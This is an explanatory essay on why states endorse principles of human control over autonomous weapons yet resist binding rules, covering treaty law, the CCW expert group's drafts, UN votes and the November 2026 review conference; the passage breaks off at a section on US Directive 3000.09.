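# Why states endorse AI safety principles while resisting binding commitments

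## What makes a commitment between states binding

An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed limits on such weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a United Nations treaty on conventional arms. They broadly agree that people should keep some control over these weapons, but have not agreed to make that control a treaty obligation. On 8 September 2026, Russia's delegate called human control an important element in keeping these weapons within the law, and in the next sentence left its "specific forms and methods" to each state. This wording comes from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript of the meeting. Understanding Russia's position requires knowing what legally binds a state and what changes once a state has bound itself.

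### How a state binds itself

No global legislature makes laws for states, so a state takes on most of its legal obligations by consenting to them. It usually does so through a treaty, a written agreement that the parties intend international law to govern. Conventions, covenants, pacts and protocols are all treaties, regardless of title, if the states that made them intended them to be legally binding.

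A state normally consents to a treaty in two steps, signature and ratification. By signing, a government endorses the text and signals that it may join. Signature alone does not oblige the state to carry out the treaty, but the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, the main code on how treaties work, bars a signatory from defeating the treaty's object and purpose in the meantime. Ratification is the formal act by which the state consents to be bound, often after a vote in its parliament. The treaty must also enter into force, which usually happens once a set number of states have ratified it. A state can sign a treaty and leave it unratified indefinitely. The United States signed Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the main modern treaty on how armies may fight, in 1977 and has never ratified it.

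A state that ratifies a treaty can still limit what it accepts. It can make a reservation, a unilateral statement that excludes or modifies a provision as it applies to that state. The Vienna Convention allows this unless the treaty rules it out or the reservation would defeat the treaty's purpose. Drafters can soften a duty in other ways, and *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) lists several. Most arms-control agreements, for example, repeat a clause from the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The clause lets a party withdraw from a binding agreement if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and that party alone judges whether they have.

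Customary law is the other main source of obligation. It arises when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it, and it binds even states that have signed no treaty on the matter. On the usual view, a state is exempt only if it objected persistently while the rule was forming. The basic rules on attacks therefore bind the United States even though it has not ratified the protocol.

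A protocol is a treaty that supplements another treaty. It binds only the states that separately consent to it, so two parties to the same original treaty can have different duties.

A political declaration can have the same ceremony, signatures and even substance as a treaty, without the legal obligation. The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that works on codifying international law, is trying to clarify how such texts work. Fife (2026), in *Non-legally binding international agreements*, presented its drafting committee's definition of them as written agreements between states or international organisations that "as such" create no rights or obligations and have no other binding effects under international law. To distinguish these texts from treaties, the committee refers to "participants" instead of "parties" and says that states "adopt" them instead of "concluding"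 them. The words "as such" leave room for indirect effects. Some committee members pointed out that a non-binding agreement can still count as evidence of how states interpret a treaty they have already joined.

Whether an agreement between states is legally binding depends on what the states intended. Abbott and colleagues note that significant agreements are presumed to be binding unless the states indicate otherwise, so drafters who want only a declaration make that clear. For example, the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West accord on security and cooperation in Europe, specified that it could not be registered with the United Nations as treaties are.

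The UN General Assembly adopts resolutions by vote, so no single government can block one. But outside the UN's internal affairs, such as its budget, the Assembly can only recommend. Its declarations still often state legal norms, and over time a non-binding text can shape what states do and expect of each other until a customary rule or a firmer agreement emerges. It can also weaken a state's objections to later steps. A government that foresees these effects has good reason to fight over the wording of a non-binding text.

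When a state moves from a declaration to a treaty, it must perform the treaty in good faith, whatever its domestic law says and however its preferences change. If it breaks the treaty, it incurs legal responsibility, and an injured state can claim reparation and, within limits, retaliate by measures such as withdrawing equivalent concessions. In a dispute, the states have to argue about the text, its exceptions and the facts, and cannot simply appeal to national interest. When a state ignores a declaration, others can still protest and apply political pressure, but they have no legal claim. Abbott and colleagues left open the empirical question of whether this difference changes how states behave, and observed only that states draft with a care that suggests they believe it does.

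### Obligation, precision and delegation

Legal force is a poor guide to how much a text demands. The scheme in *The Concept of Legalization* separates three things that the word "binding" tends to run together:

- **Obligation**: a rule legally binds the state, so that others may judge its behaviour by the rules and procedures of international law.
- **Precision**: the rule defines unambiguously what conduct it requires, authorises or forbids.
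- **Delegation**: states have given third parties, such as courts or international organisations, authority to interpret and apply the rule, to settle disputes about it and perhaps to make further rules.

Obligation, precision and delegation are each a matter of degree, and each can vary without the others. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property scores high on all three. The 1963 nuclear test ban is binding and quite precise but delegates almost no authority. The definition deliberately excludes compliance so that researchers can still ask whether states comply better with more legalised rules.

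A binding rule can be vague. Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons obliges the parties "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament, but sets no deadline or measure of success. Agenda 21, the action programme governments adopted at the 1992 Rio conference on environment and development, sets out detailed norms on many subjects but has no legal force.

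Vague wording weakens an international rule more than a domestic law. A legislature can require "due care" and leave judges to decide case by case what that means. Few international rules are backed by a court, and where there is none, the states that a vague rule is supposed to govern mostly interpret it themselves.

Russia's position looks less contradictory in these terms. Its delegate accepted obligation, saying that existing international law applies fully to weapons that use AI. He declined precision, at least on human control, and if each state settles the forms of control for itself, there is nothing to delegate. Austria's delegate wanted the opposite at the same meeting, asking for legal clarity and warning, in the United Nations transcript, against a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". A treaty that said only that humans must remain in control would be binding but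 would let each party decide what it had promised, which would satisfy neither government's account of the problem.

### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

These talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. The convention contains general provisions, while almost all the rules on particular weapons are in its five protocols. These cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. A state that joins the convention must accept at least two protocols. A new protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have consented to it, and it binds only the states that have consented. The parties added the protocol on blinding lasers in 1995, and another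 protocol would be the obvious form for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons.

The convention has 128 parties, including all the major military powers. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch stressed those powers' membership in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a 2025 briefing, because several other treaties on particular weapons lack them.

The parties held informal meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 and in 2016 set up a formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts, which began work the following year. Despite its name, the group is made up of national delegations, and every party may take part. States outside the convention, the International Committee of the Red Cross, campaign groups and academics attend as observers. In den Bosch chaired the group from 2024 to 2026, when it met for ten days a year under a mandate to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument,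 without prejudging its ...". That last phrase allowed governments to work on the same text whether or not they want a treaty. In 2025 the chair told diplomats that calling for a legally binding instrument went beyond the mandate.

The expert group cannot bind anyone. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the US Congress's research office, the group's chair drafts a report with conclusions and recommendations, and the parties adopt the final version by consensus. The parties make larger decisions, including whether to open negotiations on a protocol, at their own meetings, especially the review conference they hold roughly every five years.

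Consensus here means that no party formally objects, so a delegation that dislikes a text can let it pass in silence. But one objection is enough to block a paragraph in the expert group's report, a mandate to negotiate or the finished text of a protocol. The rule also applies to procedural matters. When the group opened its last session on 31 August 2026, Russia agreed to confirm the rules of procedure on conditions about the role of non-governmental bodies. Its delegate added that the confirmation would become void if those bodies accused states of anything. The chair took note and moved to the next item. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another machine-made transcript, records the exchange.

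In den Bosch defended the resulting slow pace, arguing that it was better to take extra time and have everybody on board than to settle for a quick fix with little support among the states that matter militarily. But any party can keep the others from moving beyond discussion. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the review conference in November 2026 again failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. States that tire of this can take the matter to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough, or write a separate treaty among themselves, but either way they risk losing the governments whose weapons concern them most.

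A protocol can be adopted only if no party objects, but no party has to join it afterwards. A government that wanted only to avoid new treaty duties could therefore let the others adopt the protocol and then decline to join. If it blocks them instead, it is presumably worried about something besides its own treaty duties, perhaps the stigma a treaty might attach to the weapons or the customary rule that might grow out of it.

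### Autonomous weapons and the law that already covers them

The definition at the head of this section comes, nearly word for word, from a US Department of Defense directive of November 2012, reproduced at the time by the Federation of American Scientists. The department last revised the directive in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered a further update within 90 days. To "engage" a target is to use force against it. The definition depends on who or what selects the target, regardless of how sophisticated the software is. UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an explainer from the UN's disarmament office, distinguishes systems that assist a human operator from autonomous weapons. By that distinction, an AI system that picks out objects on a gunner's screen but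 cannot act against them only assists. Some air-defence systems in service for decades can count as autonomous weapons, which is one reason delegations argued for years about whether a definition should include existing defensive weapons.

The expert group agreed on its own definition in September 2026. It covers a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator, resulting in loss of life. This is narrower than the American definition because it covers only lethal effects, but it may be much wider in another respect. Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated" with the weapon. EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an analysis by the international lawyer Aurel Sari, argues that the looser wording could include a whole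 network of sensors and processors, any of which might contribute to a strike. The chair maintained that the meaning had not changed and that the new words merely avoided terms that delegations understood differently. Each may be right on their own point, since the group reached agreement partly by leaving the limits of the definition unclear.

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, already applies to the use of autonomous weapons, however they are defined. Its most important rules on attacks are distinction, proportionality and precautions. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule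 of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm, and cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that it would break the other rules. Additional Protocol I sets out all three, and their core is also customary law.

None of the three rules mentions machines or human control. Applying words like "excessive" and "feasible" requires judgement about a particular attack at a particular time, and governments disagree about what follows from that. The rules can be read as already requiring whatever human control a lawful attack needs, but that reading is open to the objection that they don't specify how much control that is, or at what point between design and impact somebody has to exercise it.

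Article 36 of the same protocol applies before a weapon reaches the battlefield. A party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. On the three dimensions above, this is a firm obligation with little precision and no delegation. The article prescribes no method or standard of testing, each state reviews its own weapons, and no state has to publish its findings. Software makes the task harder because an update can change how a weapon behaves after it has passed review. In September 2026, the US delegate listed when and how to review modified systems among the questions that the expert group had not had time to settle, and France identified the same gap. If the new characterisation means that a sensor network can form part of an autonomous weapon, states may also have to review equipment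 that nobody built as a weapon. According to EJIL:Talk!, it is unclear whether the delegations intended that.

Article 36 also does not bind every government that builds such systems, because the United States, India, Israel, Pakistan and Turkey are not party to Additional Protocol I. The United States reviews its new weapons anyway under its own policy, and lawyers dispute whether customary international law would require these reviews if that policy changed.

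## What states accepted and refused in the autonomous weapons talks

### From guiding principles to draft elements

The parties to the CCW first agreed on a common text about autonomous weapons in 2019, five years after the talks began. The expert group had drawn up ten "possible guiding principles" in 2018 and added an eleventh in 2019, and the parties attached them all to the final report of their annual meeting. Under the principles, international humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons, humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and new weapons need a legal review. Under the eleventh, "human-machine interaction" can take various forms at different stages of a weapon's life and should ensure that the weapon's use complies with the law, but none of the principles requires a person to control a particular attack.

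The principles have no legal force. France and Germany later presented them as a "political declaration" through the Alliance for Multilateralism, an informal grouping of governments, according to the British advocacy group Article 36 (2019). The next review conference, in December 2021, produced nothing firmer. *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021) reports that many countries wanted a ban by then, but that Britain, India, Israel, Russia and the United States were among those opposed.

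In May 2023 the expert group agreed that states must ensure compliance with international law throughout the life cycle of these weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. That November the parties gave the group its mandate to formulate elements of an instrument. The mandate also covered "other possible measures" (quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026), so a government could take part without accepting that any instrument would follow.

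The group's chair, In den Bosch, put forward a working draft in 2024, known as the "rolling text", and revised it between rounds of talks. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that they were ready to negotiate from the text as it stood. A year later the number had reached 76, including 70 parties to the convention, according to a count by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots cited in Human Rights Watch (2026). Those 70 are a narrow majority of the 128 parties, but decisions require consensus, so a majority carries no extra formal weight.

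### Three versions of the text

The expert group's *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) followed what diplomats call the two-tier approach, which bans autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully and regulates the rest. Its bans covered weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise incapable of lawful use, and any use in which the effects of an attack cannot be anticipated and limited. States were also not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer unlawful systems, except for small numbers kept for training and developing countermeasures.

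For all other autonomous weapons, the draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed five measures by which states should ensure it:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and has due regard for ethical considerations
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
- no significant change to the mission parameters by the system itself without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission
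- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself
- a defined perimeter, and use against military objects only.

Even this version, the fullest of the three, used the language of obligation mainly where states were already bound. Its bans mostly restated existing law, since an inherently indiscriminate weapon is already illegal. The five measures went into more detail than the existing rules, and the draft introduced them with "should".

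The chair turned the rolling text into a draft report and circulated it on 7 July 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reviewed the draft before the group's last session. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) praised the bans, the measures on human control and a paragraph, absent from the December text, that required the operation of these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. It also noted two gaps: the draft did not ban autonomous weapons that target people, and it no longer limited targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. An object that is military only through its use can change status before the weapon arrives. The ICRC gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian service.

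On 3 September, with a day and a half left, the chair circulated a revision without the paragraph on manufacture and transfer. He had removed it because of a disagreement over legal form. In the United Nations transcript, he explains that some delegations rejected "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. He left the subject to future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the loss.

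Many delegations, including South Korea, Canada and France, were nevertheless ready to accept the draft as it stood. Switzerland's delegate called it the minimum basis for moving forward and warned that further deletions could endanger the whole package. The group then deleted more of the text. The table compares the main provisions in the three versions, with the middle column covering the July draft and the chair's later revisions.

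| Provision | Rolling text, December 2025 | Draft report, summer 2026 | Adopted report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict | Present | Present | Kept |
| Human control as necessary for lawful use | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Present, in varying wording | Kept, as "control and human judgement" |
| Ban on making or transferring unlawful systems | Present | Removed on 3 September | Absent |
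| Use against military objects only | Present | Absent | Absent |
| No change of mission parameters by the system alone | Present | Present | Absent |
| Regard for ethical considerations | Present | Present | Deleted |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Absent | Present | Deleted |
| References to design and development | Present | Present | Deleted |
| Legal yardstick | International law, especially humanitarian law | International law, especially humanitarian law | International humanitarian law |

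### How the September report lost its detail

The group adopted the report by consensus at the end of its session. The official date is Friday 4 September, but the chair had proposed to "stop the clock" that evening, and according to Human Rights Watch the meeting ended in the early hours of Saturday.

The fullest account of the final hours comes from a *Washington Post* report of 26 September, which drew on documents and three people familiar with the talks. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) relays the newspaper's account that American and Russian diplomats worked on the document for roughly 15 hours in a closed session. Each delegation had about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) adds that UN officials had switched off the cameras and asked civil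 society observers to leave. Neither government nor the United Nations answered the newspaper's questions.

Statements on the record support part of this. Four days later, Austria's delegate complained of "important paragraphs deleted" and of fundamental changes that a few delegations had introduced at the last minute. Panama's delegate regretted the loss of ethical considerations and of guidance on how to apply human control in practice, and Switzerland regretted the loss of some central elements. None of the three named the states responsible. Human Rights Watch named "certain states, including Russia and the United States", so others may also have been involved in the cuts.

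The newspaper also reports the deletion of a requirement that humans verify targets identified by AI before a strike, but this is harder to match to the drafts. The December text called for something looser, a human assessment of legal obligations with particular attention to the effects of the weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions. A literal duty to check every target before an attack would also fit poorly in rules for weapons whose defining feature is that they engage targets without an operator's intervention. The journalist may have been summarizing the older clause.

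The limit on changes to mission parameters, which would have stopped a weapon from significantly rewriting its own mission without human approval, seems to have been removed very late. On the Friday evening, before the final closed session, Türkiye's delegate explained how her government understood that paragraph, which suggests it was still in the text. On 8 September, France's delegate listed it among the subjects missing from the adopted report.

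The adopted report still makes human control necessary for compliance with the law. The new word order, "control and human judgement", troubled some delegations because "human" no longer clearly applied to "control". Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged the group during its last week to apply "human" to both terms. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece's delegate said he preferred the earlier wording but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Italy's delegate said they may do so "directly or indirectly". The American delegation named the paragraphs on control and human judgement and the characterisation of the weapons as the report's two main advances.

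The characterisation stayed fairly broad. Before the group adopted it without a vote, the chair recorded that it depends on what a system can do, and that the group had declined to tie it to what the system was designed for. He also explained that a particular formation of vehicles counts as a specific group of targets if the attackers have picked it out. If they give the weapon only a class of targets and the system decides which objects in that class to attack, it still counts as autonomous. A government therefore can't take a weapon outside the definition merely by programming in a list of permitted target types.

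Türkiye's statement, in the United Nations transcript, shows how a government can accept nearly all of a text about human control while refusing to be bound by it. Türkiye's delegate said that her government could join the consensus because the elements created no new obligations. Where the text used "must", it reflected only duties that each state already had, and Türkiye did not accept that these were settled customary law. In her view, the references to control set no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct control. She also restated her government's position that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument or the basis for one.

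### The General Assembly votes

Votes in the UN General Assembly show how many states support a position, which consensus decisions do not. The Assembly has adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The third, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), recalls the earlier two and affirms that both humanitarian law and human rights law apply to these weapons. The September 2026 report did not affirm that human rights law applies.

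Each resolution goes first to the First Committee, where all UN members deal with disarmament, and then to the full Assembly. The committee's votes allow a comparison across all four years:

| Year | In favour | Against | Abstaining | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | In favour |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | In favour |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against |

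The small group of states opposed to the resolutions changed over time. In 2023 Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against, and China abstained. In 2024 only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. The United States supported both resolutions, then joined Russia in opposing the 2025 one. That year it also reversed its position on a separate resolution about military AI, warning of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. On 29 October 2026 the opponents were Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States.

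The Assembly's requests also became more demanding, but support held up. In 2023 it asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and in 2024 it arranged consultations in New York. The 2026 text called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", as quoted in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). But "instrument" can mean a treaty or something weaker, and a vote in the Assembly does not commit any government in the CCW talks in Geneva. The 163 votes therefore show wide support for starting negotiations, but they are much weaker evidence of how many governments would accept a binding result.

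### The November 2026 review conference

Three weeks after that vote, the parties met in Geneva to decide what should follow the expert group's report. They had two proposals for negotiating a protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on new weapons, had proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

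In September, the United States had instead asked for a mandate of several years, with more sessions each year, subgroups on particular legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. The talks would continue to clarify how existing law applies. The US delegate did not rule out an instrument, but said that developing one would take still more detailed work. Løvold reports that the United States and Russia both preferred discussions to negotiations, and voluntary guidelines to a protocol.

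The conference ran from 16 November to the early morning of 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Its publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, and some of the article's reporting on the closed meetings is hearsay from the corridors, but its description of the outcome matches the Associated Press's.

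On the Monday, Russia blocked the agenda. A clear majority then supported Schialer's plan for a protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states backed the one-year deadline. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the plan were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. Some delegations wanted to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". Others had qualified the future text's purpose so that it would mainly clarify or codify existing law, with new rules only "where necessary".

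On Friday afternoon delegates were shown a compromise proposal to negotiate a "framework protocol". They were unsure what that meant, since the CCW is already a framework with protocols attached. During the night the majority gave way on the legal form in stages. The "framework protocol" became a plain "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then a similar instrument without that presumption.

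At about two in the morning, the proposal no longer promised a treaty. It was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly still objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the proposal no longer included the prohibitions. The meeting ended just before five, according to the *Guardian*, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

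The proposal under discussion at two o'clock left the instrument's legal status open, so Russia apparently wanted to avoid even a process whose name and declared content pointed towards new limits. The reason may be more ordinary, as Russia's head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind, though other delegates suspected this was a bargaining tactic.

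The final mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, after two more years of talks. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty. Campaigners called it watered down. It is a small step forward from the 2023 mandate, since the group must now produce an instrument rather than just elements of one. The instrument could still be a protocol, but the parties would have to agree on that by consensus too.

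### China's position

Unlike Russia and the United States, China has spoken in favour of a ban since 2018. In April of that year its delegation said it wanted a short protocol against the use, but not the development, of fully autonomous lethal weapons. China defines these weapons very narrowly, which limits what such a protocol would prohibit.

In a 2022 working paper submitted to the expert group, China divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones and proposed banning the unacceptable. It listed five basic characteristics of unacceptable weapons: they are lethal; they operate without human intervention or control throughout a task; nobody can stop them once they have started; they kill and maim regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets; and they learn from their surroundings in ways that expand their abilities beyond what humans expect. Acceptable weapons can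 be highly autonomous, provided that they remain under human control and a person can suspend them at any time.

The list is usually read to mean that a weapon must have all five characteristics to fall under the ban. On that reading, the ban would cover almost no system that armed forces want, because commanders already have reasons to avoid a weapon that they cannot switch off and that attacks regardless of the target. A drone that hunts for tanks by itself but accepts an order to return would be acceptable, although it fits the wider characterisation that the expert group adopted in September 2026. China joined the consensus on that characterisation, which describes the weapons but does not ban any of them.

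In a brief statement four days later, China's delegate welcomed the report and supported the continuous development of rules within the convention. According to the United Nations transcript, he also hoped for "consensus-based negotiations" on a "mutually acceptable mandate". He was referring to negotiations on the next mandate and did not ask for negotiations on a treaty.

### What different governments accept

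Nearly all the governments in these talks accept that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that lawful use requires some human control. They disagree about what should follow from this, but they do not divide neatly into supporters and opponents of a treaty.

The seven states behind the one-year proposal want a protocol soon, with specific bans and rules. Norway has asked for a strong mandate to negotiate prohibitions and regulations, and Egypt for a fixed time limit. South Africa also wants negotiations, but warned in September against moving them to another forum. To get around the deadlock, Panama's delegate suggested exploring Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of the parties can have a conference called to consider a new protocol. The 70 parties that support negotiations would be enough to call one, but adopting a protocol there would again run into the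 problem of consensus.

Britain, France and Germany backed negotiations that left the legal form open. For Britain, backing negotiations was a considerable change from 2021. France's delegate said in September that the new mandate could be to negotiate a future instrument, but that he would work with others on whatever could command consensus. Switzerland's stated goal is a legally binding instrument, but it is close to these three in practice because it would accept a combination of legally and politically binding elements.

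Japan and South Korea put the participation of the major military powers ahead of any particular legal outcome. Both accepted the chair's draft of 3 September and wanted the expert group to continue. India was more guarded. It supported the agreed elements and suggested that states use the group to compare how they apply them at home. But it also asked for time to deliberate, opposed stigmatising the technology and did not want parallel sets of rules. It voted against the Assembly's resolution in 2023 but was not among the five opponents in 2026.

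China would accept a ban in law, on a class of weapons that may have no members.

The governments most resistant to new law also differ. The United States is willing to discuss in detail how existing rules apply, and wants more meeting time to do so. Türkiye accepts a document that records where states agree, as long as it does not lead to a treaty, though it did not vote against the 2026 resolution. Russia accepts the least. Its delegate saw no convincing case for any new restriction or prohibition, wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion, and would let each state decide what forms human control should take.

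## The argument that existing law is enough

In September 2026 Russia's delegate said briefly that existing law is enough. The United States had argued this at length two years earlier, in a submission to the UN Secretary-General. It said that humanitarian law already governs every attack and places duties on people and states. It argued that no single standard for human involvement would fit, because the involvement a lawful attack needs depends on the weapon and the setting. It also warned that new bans could block weapons that would spare civilians. It concluded that states should clarify existing law and choose their own methods of applying it.

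### Duties on people, not machines

Humanitarian law regulates how people conduct attacks, and the United States argued that nothing in it forbids a weapon from selecting its own targets. It said states had for decades used, without legal controversy, weapons that can select and engage targets, including the Aegis system on warships, the ground-based Patriot air-defence system and some homing missiles that lock on only after launch. Where no specific rule fits a new weapon, the United States relied on the Martens clause, a provision dating from 1899 that keeps people under the protection of custom, "the laws of humanity" and "the dictates of the public conscience".

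Much of this practice concerns defence against missiles and aircraft. It shows that the law permits machines to select targets in some settings, but it is weaker evidence that the law permits a weapon that searches a town for vehicles.

The expert group agreed in 2019 that humanitarian law "imposes obligations on States, parties to armed conflict and individuals, not machines". The United States concluded from this that the person using a weapon has to make the legal judgements, such as telling a soldier from a civilian or weighing civilian harm against military gain. Critics often ask whether a machine can make these judgements. On the American view it does not have to, and the legal question is whether the person using the weapon could properly rely on it in a particular attack.

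The argument also responds to the fear that nobody will be responsible when an autonomous weapon kills civilians. A state is responsible for whatever its armed forces do with the weapon, individuals remain responsible for their own violations, and automatic logs might make investigations easier. But responsibility under existing law requires a violation. If a commander relies in good faith on a well-tested weapon and it hits a school bus, there may be no violation and nobody to hold responsible. Defenders can reply that the same is true when a guided missile malfunctions. This reply is more convincing for rare mechanical faults than for software whose errors its users cannot predict.

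### Judgement and control

Many supporters of a treaty ask for "meaningful human control". The United States does not use the phrase in its own policies and prefers to speak of human judgement. Its submission explained the difference with the example of an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve every strike a weapon recommends. Such an operator might control every aspect of the weapon and still exercise little judgement over the use of force.

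Automation can also improve judgement by taking over basic tasks and leaving the operator more time to understand the situation. The United States gave the example of a US Air Force system that takes control of an aircraft about to hit the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed. The pilot briefly loses control, but the system does what the pilot would have wanted.

The main military example is air defence. Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects ships, can hit incoming missiles much faster and more accurately than a human gunner could. Less human involvement can therefore be more appropriate, and the United States expects such cases to become more common as autonomous functions improve.

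These examples make a strong case against requiring a person to approve every engagement. The rolling text of December 2025 instead limited the targets, duration and area of an attack, and a ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles could probably operate within those limits. In September 2026 the American delegation accepted a text that referred to "control and human judgement", so the distinction between the two terms did not prevent agreement.

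The button-pressing example is also a problem for the Pentagon's own definition, which counts a weapon as autonomous only if it can engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon that needs someone to press a button each time falls outside that definition, even if the person presses it with little thought. In *Defining Autonomy*, CSIS, a Washington research institute, proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, which could bring such cases within the definition.

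### The claim that autonomy can protect civilians

According to the United States, AI could combine data from several sensors to identify targets more accurately, and could direct a strike at a particular point on a target from a particular angle. Commanders could also wait longer before striking and learn more about who is nearby. Bans on new weapons might then favour existing "dumb" weapons that put civilians at greater risk. In September 2026, Russia's delegate similarly saw "big advantages" in autonomous weapons and said they could significantly reduce the negative impact of their use, according to the United Nations transcript.

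The United States also applied this argument to the risk of escalation. It said that a system that intercepts an attack gives a government more time to decide how to respond, and that losing an uncrewed aircraft kills no pilot and so may create less pressure to retaliate. It conceded that a state that designs or tests its weapons badly could cause an unintended escalation, but was not persuaded that this called for new arms control.

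These benefits are potential. The American submission gave examples rather than casualty figures, and an army could use the extra precision to attack more targets instead of sparing more civilians. The argument also has little force against the two-tier approach, which would leave lawful weapons available. It is stronger against a wider ban, such as the one the ICRC wants on autonomous weapons that target people, because such a ban would apply even to a weapon that was better than a soldier at telling combatants from civilians.

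### The Draft Articles of 2023

The United States did not think repeating the existing rules was enough. In 2023, it submitted *Draft Articles on Autonomous Weapon Systems* to the expert group with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The sponsors presented the articles as a statement of what existing law requires and of measures to carry it out, although the title suggests a treaty.

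The articles follow the two-tier approach. States must not design an autonomous weapon to:

- target civilians or civilian objects, or spread terror among civilians
- conduct engagements that would invariably cause excessive civilian harm
- conduct engagements that would not be the responsibility of the commanders and operators using it.

With any other autonomous weapon, combatants must rely on its autonomous functions in good faith and with due diligence. Whether they may rely on a function can depend on how well it is likely to perform, the alternatives in customary military practice and the urgency of the situation. Commanders and operators must intend to strike military objectives, or to deny the enemy a specific location that is itself a military objective. They must also consider precautions, such as operating the weapon when fewer civilians are likely to be present, giving warnings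 or monitoring the weapon during the attack. States should provide understandable controls, training and rules of engagement.

This adds detail on reliance, which the basic rules leave open. But commanders would still have to weigh the factors themselves. Urgency presumably allows them to rely on a function that performs less well than they would otherwise accept, and the articles, as the United States summarised them, set no minimum standard of performance.

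In 2023 the State Department told Breaking Defense, a trade publication, that treaty negotiations were likely to fail while governments disagreed about which weapons they meant and what the problem was. A year later, the United States wanted the expert group to clarify existing law before identifying any gaps. Its version of the argument therefore leaves open, at least in principle, the possibility that existing law is not enough.

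### Directive 3000.09

The best-known national policy for controlling autonomous weapons is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It replaced a 2012 directive and requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

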